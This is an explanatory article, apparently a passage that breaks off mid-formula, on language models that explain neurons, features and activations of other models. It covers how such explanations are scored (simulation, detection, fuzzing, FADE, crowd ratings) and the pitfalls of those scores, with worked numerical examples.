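# Language models as explainers and critics of other models, and how to validate their explanations with people

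## What it means for a language model to explain another model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text how to continue it, which also lets it answer questions and write prose. Since about 2023, researchers have used such models to write explanations of other machine-learning models, and sometimes of themselves. These explanations are needed because a modern model consists of millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and reading those numbers does not show why a bank's model refused a loan or why a chatbot gave a certain answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such results. For years it mostly produced charts and scores. Now a language model often writes the explanation in plain sentences, which someone then has to check for accuracy.

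The best-known early case is OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, responded to. Most descriptions did badly on OpenAI's own test, and only just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of a perfect score of 1.

### The roles, in one example

Suppose an online shop runs a model that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative. An engineer picks one of its neurons, number 412, and collects the twenty reviews that activate it most strongly. A language model reads them and writes, "This neuron detects complaints about late delivery."

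The review classifier is the *subject model*, the model someone wants to understand, and the language model that wrote the sentence is the *explainer*. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) uses both terms this way, though other researchers call the subject model the "target model". A *simulator* is a language model that predicts how strongly the neuron will react to new text, given only the sentence and that text. The closer its predictions are to the real reactions, the higher the sentence scores. A *critic* is a language model that looks for faults in the sentence, for instance by inventing reviews on which the sentence should fail. OpenAI already used a similar step, in which GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its description based on how the neuron reacted to them, and scores went up. The *reader* is the person the explanation is meant to help,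 here perhaps the engineer or the shop's manager.

One model can have more than one role. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator in OpenAI's work, and a model that explains its own answer is both explainer and subject.

### Activations, neurons and features

The classifier turns the words of a review into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it outputs a verdict. The numbers in between are called *activations*. A *neuron* is roughly one position in such a list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it more exactly as one of the intermediate dimensions in a feed-forward layer, which processes each word further after the attention step has mixed in its context. A neuron "fires" when its value is positive.

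Single neurons are often hard to describe because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 412, for example, might fire on late parcels, bread recipes and German dates. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. Researchers therefore also look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that they treat as single units of meaning. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as a certain amount of neuron 412, plus a little of neuron 9, minus some of neuron 77.

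The common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*. It approximates an activation *a* as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

a ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ,

where there are usually many more directions than neurons but almost all the weights z are zero for any given word. An encoder computes the weights from the activation, a decoder rebuilds the activation from the weights, and training favours good rebuilding with few weights in use. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting directions "candidate" features, and the caution is deserved. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features in it. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. On activations from real models, versions with partly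 random directions or firing patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A neat label on a feature is thus rather weak evidence that the model actually works with that feature.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

We can ask whether the sentence about late delivery sounds right, whether it is true of the neuron, and whether it helps anybody do anything. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for the first two. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use *actionability* for the third, meaning an explanation's ability to help people make better-informed decisions and act on them.

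A description of even a single neuron can be faithful in two senses. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) first test whether the neuron fires on all inputs that fit the description and on no others. They separately test whether the neuron has the causal effect that the description implies. Neuron 412 might track late deliveries perfectly but have no effect on the classifier's output. To test for a causal effect, an experimenter runs one review through the model, replaces the neuron's value with its value on a different review, and checks whether the output changes as the description implies. In their terms, the first test shows whether the network *encodes* a concept, and the second shows whether it *uses* that concept.

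An explanation can easily be plausible and false. A model might say that neuron 412 fires on complaints because its twenty strongest examples happened to be complaints, when the neuron actually fires on the word "days" and would fire just as well on "the battery lasts for days". Huang and colleagues give a clearer example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but was described as "year 2000 and 2001". A test on a handful of random excerpts will almost never catch this mistake, because 2001 is so rare in ordinary text.

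An accurate explanation of a model can also sound absurd. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The paper's explanation method pointed to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation was still right about the model, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It was also very useful, since it showed that nobody should rely on the classifier. If raters had scored the explanation on how sensible it sounded, they would presumably have marked it down for exposing the fault.

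An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and in practice both views can be right. The highlights help a user decide whether to accept an answer, because they indicate whether it is correct. But they would mislead anyone who took them as the model's reasons and, for example, edited the highlighted words to get a different answer.

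Faithful explanations are not always useful either. A printout of neuron 412's value on every word of a million reviews is accurate but does not help the manager. Plausible explanations can also fail to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge, for example, whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most groups also saw a written explanation of it. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not measurably improve accuracy.

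Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers instead rely on indirect tests, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, rather than demanding a yes or no.

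### Four kinds of explanation

The sentence about neuron 412 is a *description of a component*. The explainer is given examples of inputs that make a neuron or feature fire, and it describes what they have in common.

A second kind is *prose read from an activation*, which describes what the network holds as it processes one word of a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true statements. The resulting prose is often informative, but it contains *confabulations*, specific claims that the explainer invented. For example, the explanation for a passage about a dynasty may name a king of that dynasty whom the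 passage never mentions.

When nobody can inspect a model's internals, an explainer can still produce an *account of a black box by querying it*. It might send the shop's classifier pairs of reviews that differ only in the delivery date, compare the verdicts, and write down the rule it infers. The last kind is a *model's account of its own answer*, as when a chatbot gives its reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such accounts are introspection, since the model produces its reasons by the same process as its answers and has no separate view of that process. Such accounts can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they had read its explanations.

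All four usually reach the reader as a fixed text, although a reader may also question the explainer over several turns.

### From attribution scores to prose

Before language models were used to explain other models, the usual approach was *post-hoc attribution*, which leaves the trained model unchanged and scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, does this by fitting a simple model around a single prediction. Take the review "The parcel came three weeks late". LIME deletes words at random to make many variants, gets the classifier's output for each, and gives more weight to variants that stay close to the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present. Formally it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

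L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L is the weighted squared difference between *g* and the real model *f*, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. They describe how the classifier behaves near this one review and may be wrong elsewhere.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature of an input a value for one prediction. "Feature" here means part of the input, such as income or a word, rather than a direction as above. The value is the average of what the feature adds over all combinations of the other features. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of a negative review at 0.2 with neither "weeks" nor "late" present, 0.3 with "weeks" alone, 0.5 with "late" alone and 0.9 with both. Then "late" raises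 the chance by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added after "weeks", so its value is 0.45. The same calculation gives "weeks" 0.25, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.7. *Saliency maps*, or heat maps, show such scores as colours over a text or an image.

These methods have known weaknesses. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Transparent AI* that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output, and that SHAP takes a lot of computation and depends on the method chosen to "remove" a feature. The two can also disagree. In the credit model that Pratama and Tseng (2026) built in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, LIME and SHAP largely agreed on which ten features mattered most but only weakly on their order. Still, an attribution is easy to test because it is a definite claim. One can erase the words that supposedly matter and check whether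 the model's prediction changes.

A language model mostly makes explanations easier to read. Few loan applicants can use a SHAP value of +0.135. Given the SHAP values and the applicant's details, a language model can write that the requested repayment period was 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), general readers found the written version more convincing in 93.2% of cases, and Marusich and colleagues report that in the same line of work, readers' measured understanding of the model tended to improve greatly too. Free text can also name a concept, such as lateness, that no single highlighted word expresses.

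A false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often five language models made errors in their explanations. The models turned the three largest SHAP values into prose for 400 people whom another model had turned down for credit, a promotion or law school, or had assigned to remedial classes. The most common error was the *plausible falsehood*, in which the text presents a feature that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. The two small models made this error with 51–59% of favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%.

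The errors agree with common sense, which makes them hard to spot. In the German credit data, a "critical" credit history and having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, and even the two best models did so only 80–94% of the time. When all three top features favoured a student, some models invented a difficulty, telling students who had never failed a class that "you've faced challenges in the past". Pratama and Tseng audited a case with the same fault, in which a small model reversed the direction of three of the four factors in its prompt, even though they had restricted the prompt to the top factors and told the model to use no numerals. They argue that because readers prefer prose to tables, a wrong narrative does more harm than a wrong table.

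Better models have clearly removed most of these errors. But this is also the easiest case to check, because the prose can be compared directly with the SHAP values. A perfect score would show that the prose matches the SHAP values, but not whether the SHAP values match the model. A neuron description or a chatbot's stated reasons have no such reference to compare against, so somebody has to construct a test.

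### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort tests of interpretability by who takes part and what they do. They argue that a study's claim should match the type of evaluation it uses.

*Application-grounded* evaluation uses real users on the real task. The shop's engineers would try to repair an actual fault in the classifier using the descriptions of neuron 412 and its neighbours. Evaluators would compare their results with those of engineers who had descriptions written by people, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call an important baseline. This is slow and expensive, but it gives the strongest evidence that an explanation helps these people with this job.

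*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with people, usually lay participants, on a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output on a new input (the test of *simulatability*), or work out what change to the input would change the output. The results support general claims about what people understand or prefer, but which claims they support depends heavily on the exact task. The 93.2% figure comes from asking people what convinced them, so it supports only a claim about plausibility. The experiment with 320 people tested decisions, so it provides evidence about usefulness, though for online volunteers and not for teachers or loan officers.

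*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality, without involving people, so by itself it supports claims only about that measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model being measured, or when a method is still immature.

Which of these levels gives the best evidence depends on the question. Doshi-Velez and Kim were asking whether people can understand a model, and the final test of that is with people. For faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluation should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation or, as the punctuation example shows, on users' success at a task. Swapping a neuron's value and watching the output requires no participants and gives better evidence about the neuron than any survey.

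Simulators, language models that predict a neuron's activations from a description, don't fit neatly into this scheme because they take the place of human participants. Researchers need to show that people also do well with the descriptions that a simulator does well with before they treat its score as evidence about human readers.

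## Describing neurons and features from examples, and scoring the descriptions

Most work on describing neurons with language models builds on a procedure called *explain-then-simulate*, which Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023. They used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. Researchers now also use the procedure for sparse-autoencoder features, since a feature, like a neuron, takes one value on each word of a text.

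### Explain, then simulate

For neuron 412 in the shop's review classifier, the procedure would run like this:

1. Run a large number of reviews through the classifier and record the neuron's activation on every *token*, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Keep the passages with the highest activations. OpenAI kept the top five.
2. Show the explainer these passages with their activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
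3. Take passages that the explainer has not seen. Give the simulator the description and the bare text, and have it predict the activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

The score in step 4 is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where aᵢ is the true activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens in all passages. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the truth, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

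Suppose the true activations on the five words of the review "Parcel came three weeks late" are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6. Given the description "complaints about late delivery", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8, so r = 34/√(26 × 48) ≈ 0.96. Given "mentions of parcels", it might predict 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and r would be −0.44. Doubling every prediction or adding 1 to each would change neither result, so the simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

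OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on the texts that activated it most strongly. About a thousand neurons scored this high, but most were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting neurons. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. A high correlation doesn't show what the neuron does in the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. Because the description captures only a correlation, it could also fit the neuron's behaviour very poorly on kinds of text that nobody tested.

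### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, and a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five scores that need less compute. Later researchers have mostly used two of them, *detection* and *fuzzing*.

In detection, a language model reads the description and a few passages and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, draws activating passages from different tenths of the activation distribution, so that the test includes weak activations as well as strong ones. It adds twenty random passages that do not activate the feature and shows the model the mixed passages five at a time. Detection needs fewer worked examples in the prompt and less input and output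 text than simulation, and smaller models can do it reliably.

Fuzzing is closer to simulation because it also tests whether the description picks out the right words. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they match the description. For neuron 412, an activating item might be "The parcel came three weeks «late»" and a non-activating one "«The» soup was far too salty". If the neuron actually fires on the word "days", as in the earlier example, the description "complaints about late delivery" could still do well at detection, provided most of the activating passages are complaints. In fuzzing, "days" would be marked, and the scorer could judge that the word doesn't match the description because it is not a complaint.

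The usual score for both is *balanced accuracy*:

BA = ½ × (share of activating items answered "yes" + share of non-activating items answered "no").

Balancing is needed because the two groups often differ in size. With twenty activating items and five non-activating ones, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as coin flips. A scorer that gets 18 of the 20 and 3 of the 5 right has a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

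### Why the strongest examples are not enough

To check a description with people, researchers have usually shown them the inputs that activate a neuron most and asked whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only *recall*, the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and not *precision*, the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron.

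Suppose a collection of 10,000 images contains 1,000 animals, 100 of which are dogs, and a neuron in an image classifier fires on exactly the dogs. Raters who see only images that fire the neuron will agree that "animal" fits every one of them. They never see the 900 cats, horses and birds on which the neuron stays silent. Here is how three descriptions score on the full collection, if half the dogs are puppies:

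| Description | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "animal" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| "puppy" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The correlation for "animal" comes from treating firing and fitting as 0 or 1. Both happen in 1% of images. If they were independent, both would happen in 1% × 10% = 0.1%, so the covariance is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.0995 and 0.3, gives 0.30. Balanced accuracy falls only slightly, because the 900 images that "animal" wrongly fits are a small part of the 9,900 on which the neuron is silent.

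Correlation is this strict only on a representative sample. OpenAI scored its descriptions on a mix of top-activating and random passages, which greatly reduces the simulation needed. If we do the same with the images, taking the 25 that activate the neuron most and 25 at random, the random half will typically contain two or three animals that are not dogs, and the correlation for "animal" will be about 0.9 instead of 0.30.

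Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for whether a score penalizes descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. Both start with the correct labels for a neuron, which mark the inputs that contain its concept. The *missing labels test* deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons.

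They tried 18 scores on vision and language models. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and two overlap measures called F1 and intersection over union. In the extra labels test, they added false labels, which should lower the score. Recall never fell. Balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of neurons, and correlation fell for 60% when computed on top-and-random samples but for more than 99% on a uniform sample. The scores fail mainly because some concepts are rare. When a concept appears in more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall passes the extra labels test. As concepts get rarer, the failing scores gradually stop distinguishing a perfect description from one that is far too broad. This is a problem for sparse autoencoders, whose features are designed to fire rarely.

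Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores more directly on neurons whose concept they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, by checking whether each score ranked the right descriptions above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for top-and-random correlation.

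Huang and colleagues had earlier tested the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about in OpenAI's release. They found high error rates and little or no causal effect of the kind described. The simulation scores were probably high because half the test was on texts where the neuron was bound to fire.

The same bias affects the writing of descriptions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's impact on the network's output is spread quite evenly across all inputs, so an explainer that is given only the top examples misses much of what the neuron does. The paper instead describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, which can cover both weak and strong activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues gave their explainer 40 passages and recommended drawing them from a broad range of activations. Descriptions based only on the top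 examples tend to be more concise but leave out part of the neuron's behaviour.

### Telling one bad description from another

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each description in four ways, because an engineer cannot tell from a single number what to fix.

*Clarity* measures whether the description is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model writes new texts from the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on random natural texts. If P is the probability that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, clarity is |2P − 1|. It is 0 when the two groups' activations are indistinguishable and 0.8 when the written text activates the feature more strongly nine times in ten.

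*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to natural texts. A language model rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each text, and the researchers drop the "partly present" texts before comparing the other two groups.

*Purity* measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that contain the described concept. The researchers rank the same natural texts by activation and compute the *average precision*. For each text that contains the concept, they calculate the share of texts ranked at or above it that also contain the concept, then average these shares. If only the first and third texts contain the concept, purity is (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83.

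In this framework, *faithfulness* has a narrower meaning than usual and covers only the feature's causal effect on the subject model's output. The researchers scale the feature by various factors while the model writes, and count how often the concept appears. The score is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of output containing the concept when the feature is set to zero and R is the highest share at any setting. If the concept never becomes more common, the score is 0. A rise from 10% to 25% would score 0.17.

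The combination of scores can point to the fault. In the cases that Puri and colleagues show:

- A feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is "belt". Clarity is low, because texts about belts do not activate it. Responsiveness and purity are high, because the natural texts that do activate it contain the word.
- A feature reacts strongly to "each" and also to many unrelated words, so clarity and purity both drop.
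- A description captures a feature's main concept, but the feature has others as well. Purity is low.
- A description is too broad, which lowers responsiveness and purity.

Clarity should be read alongside the other scores. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated texts favour descriptions that are too specific. If a feature fires on all cats but is described as "black cat", every text written about black cats will activate it and clarity will be high. The error would show up as a low purity score, since tabby cats activate the feature just as strongly.

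Simulation scores miss some of this. Puri and colleagues compared published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, setting the top 10% by simulation score against the rest of their sample. Clarity and responsiveness were only marginally better in the top group, and purity was worse. A different team had fine-tuned the explainer that wrote those descriptions on examples that scored well in simulation, so it had presumably learned to write descriptions that get high simulation scores.

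Tests with the framework also offer some practical guidance on writing descriptions. For features in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders, clarity rose from 0.53 with no worked examples in the explainer's prompt to 0.61 with twenty. Showing fifty activating passages instead of five raised it from 0.56 to 0.60. The choice of explainer mattered more, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model reaching 0.39 and GPT-4o reaching 0.61. Features from larger autoencoders were harder to describe. Clarity fell from 0.57 at 16,000 features to 0.46 at 65,000, perhaps because the larger autoencoders' concepts are finer and harder to put into words. Some systems also let the explainer run its own experiments before writing a description.

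Almost none of this improved the causal score, which stayed around 0.17 for the autoencoder features and 0.01 for ordinary neurons. Describing a feature by the words it makes the model more likely to output scored 0.29, against 0.21 for descriptions from activating texts in the same comparison. It also had the lowest clarity of any method there, as one would expect, because such a description contains no information about what activates the feature. The causal score can also be too low for correct descriptions, since a neuron that suppresses a concept will score close to zero even if its description is right.

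### Scores earned without reading the description

All these scoring methods assume that the scorer uses the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well rules could do the scorer's task without it. The main test used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of features and their scores. A typical run has twenty activating passages and five non-activating ones, with some tokens marked in each. Chen's rules use only the positions of the marks, not the description or the words.

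The simplest rule is to count the marked tokens in each passage. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum. In a non-activating passage, which has no activations to use, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating passage, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which are not marked in the activating passages, so the non-activating passages end up with more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9 for features of GPT-2. Neuronpedia describes its score as marking random tokens in the same proportion in both groups, so the difference is evidently unintended. In one run, every activating passage had one mark and every non-activating passage had two, so counting alone was enough to classify all 25 items correctly.

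Chen's rule is to answer "yes" unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to non-activating passages. Over 1,001 runs on 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

The rule has an advantage here because Chen gives it the mark count of the non-activating passages. A weaker version works without that number. It compares all the passages in a run and answers "yes" for any with fewer marks than the run's largest count. Chen found this version after looking at the data, where it scored 0.905, and then tested it on 500 new features under a plan fixed in advance. It still beat the language models on those features, but on a small set of runs for Gemma, a newer model, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

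| Fuzzing runs | Language models that read the description | Rule that only counts marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, rule told the mark count | 0.838 | 0.969 |
| GPT-2, new features, no hint | 0.844 | 0.902 |
| Gemma, rule told the mark count | 0.794 | 0.981 |
| Gemma, no hint | 0.794 | 0.837 (unresolved) |

The Gemma results come from only 27 runs on 12 features, and the interval for the difference without the hint is −0.134 to 0.171.

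Token position alone can also produce high scores. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91% of the activating passages the peak is on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others yields an average simulation correlation of 0.732. Current versions of EleutherAI's software no longer centre passages by default, but Chen found that these versions mark the same position in every non-activating passage. A rule that uses only the marked position scores 0.978.

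OpenAI's original data has a similar problem. Its files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 was not shown the order, so its simulations could not have exploited it. But the comparison shows how much of a pooled correlation can come from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them matter. A description that names the topic of those passages can legitimately raise the correlation in this way, but Chen recommends reporting the correlation within passages separately.

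A cue in the data does not prove that the scorers used it. Chen compared activating passages within the same run and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted those without a mark in the centre 24 percentage points less often than those with one. For Llama-3.1-70B the gap was about 4 points and could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to count marks. Chen then rebuilt the items so that both groups drew their marks from the same distribution. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance level, while Llama's score changed by only 0.001. Llama had apparently been using the text and the description, but the original score alone could not show this.

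A better control is to give the scorer the wrong description. Chen cut fresh passages at random points, so that position was uninformative, and ran simulations with Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Jev's average correlation over 49 features was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. These are simulation correlations and cannot be compared with the fuzzing accuracies above. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019, so both models' scores clearly depended on the descriptions. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and the score with a shuffled description does not. The standard is worth applying elsewhere too, since simulators that predict a classifier's answers can also do so without using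 the explanation they are given.

A fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 is little evidence that a description is good when counting marks gives 0.97. But Chen's conclusion is about the level of the scores, and does not show that published rankings of features, explainers or autoencoders are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the old and new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732. A published difference between two Gemma autoencoders also remained when Chen removed the cue from the marks. These results are fairly weak reassurance, because a cue that Chen deliberately added raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking. Nobody knows whether the test would detect a real change in ranking.

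There are other reasons to be careful with rankings. Chen cites work by van der Ben and colleagues in which the scoring pipeline's settings affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did, and fuzzing scores were the least stable. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, add that such scores conflate the quality of the explainer, the scorer and the feature. A low score might mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or only that the explainer described it badly.

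### Having people rate across all inputs

Human raters could settle some of these doubts if they see more than the strongest examples. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found an affordable way to estimate the full correlation from crowd ratings. Their study covers only vision models. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, see a description and 15 images and select those that contain the described concept.

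Labelling all 50,000 images in a standard test set to score one description of one neuron would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no examples of the concept described. If the concept appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 180 has a 16% chance of missing it.

*Importance sampling* deals with this by drawing the informative images more often and then giving them less weight. The correlation is an average over all images of the product āᵢc̄ᵢ, where āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the label for the concept, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most images contribute almost nothing. In the dog example, with the description "dog", the 100 dogs supply 99% of the total and the other 9,900 images supply 1%. The best plan is to draw each image with a probability proportional to the size of its product. The labels are unknown before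 the study, so the researchers use guesses from SigLIP, a cheap model that scores how well a text matches an image. They mix in some uniform sampling in case the guesses are wrong:

q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x),

where p is the uniform distribution. Each sampled product then gets the weight p/q. An image that was 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for a fiftieth as much, which keeps the estimate from being biased towards the images that SigLIP favoured. This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

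The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes, which distort scores most when a concept is rare. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, measured an error rate of about 13%. At that rate, a single rater labeling the 10,000 images would correctly label 87 of the 100 dogs and wrongly label 1,287 other images as dogs. The perfect description "dog" would then get a correlation of only about 0.21, lower than "animal" gets with perfect labels.

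Several raters per image help, but a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. Bayes' rule takes it into account. If a share π of images contains the concept, each rater errs with probability η, and k out of m raters say "yes", then the probability that the concept is really there is

π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

With π = 1%, η = 13% and three raters, an image with two "yes" votes has only about a 6% probability of showing a dog, and an image with three has about a 75% probability. A majority vote would have treated both images as certainly showing dogs. The researchers use these probabilities as the labels when they compute the correlation.

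The 2026 version measured a higher error rate, about 23%. With the same 1% starting point, even three "yes" votes would leave the probability at about 27%. The researchers therefore prefer to start from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of one figure for all images. If SigLIP puts the chance of a dog at 50%, two "yes" votes out of three raise it to about 77% at the 23% error rate. Combining ratings this way cut the number needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together the two techniques cut the cost of the evaluation by a factor of about 40, from about $90,000 to $2,160.

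That paid for 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image. The descriptions came from five methods and covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, here restricted to one concept per neuron, had the highest correlations and was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two methods based on recent language models did no better than simpler ones, and *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the strongest inputs, which made their descriptions too specific. Even the best correlations were only around 0.2. Rater noise must explain some of this, but the paper takes the low correlations mainly as a sign that the descriptions, or the neurons themselves, still need much improvement.

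The ratings depend partly on SigLIP, which chooses the images and supplies the starting probabilities. SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the human study, so it may be enough for a quick comparison of methods. Crowd workers lack specialist knowledge, so a study that relies on them may favour simple descriptions over accurate technical ones. For neurons that respond to particular skin diseases, for example, the raters would have to be dermatologists.

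## Turning a model's activations into prose, and checking for invented claims

A neuron description covers one neuron across many texts, while a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes what a model encodes at one word of one text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in May 2026. Anthropic has used it to look for problems in new models before release.

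### From activation to text and back

Suppose the shop also runs a chatbot, and a customer writes to it, "The parcel came three weeks late." At the word "late", each layer of the chatbot produces an activation. An NLA explains the activation from one chosen layer, using two language models that both start as copies of the chatbot. The chatbot itself does not change. The *verbalizer*, which is the explainer, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages, perhaps "complaint about a late delivery; a demand for a refund will probably follow". The *reconstructor* receives only that text and tries to reproduce the original numbers.

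Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstructed numbers,

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

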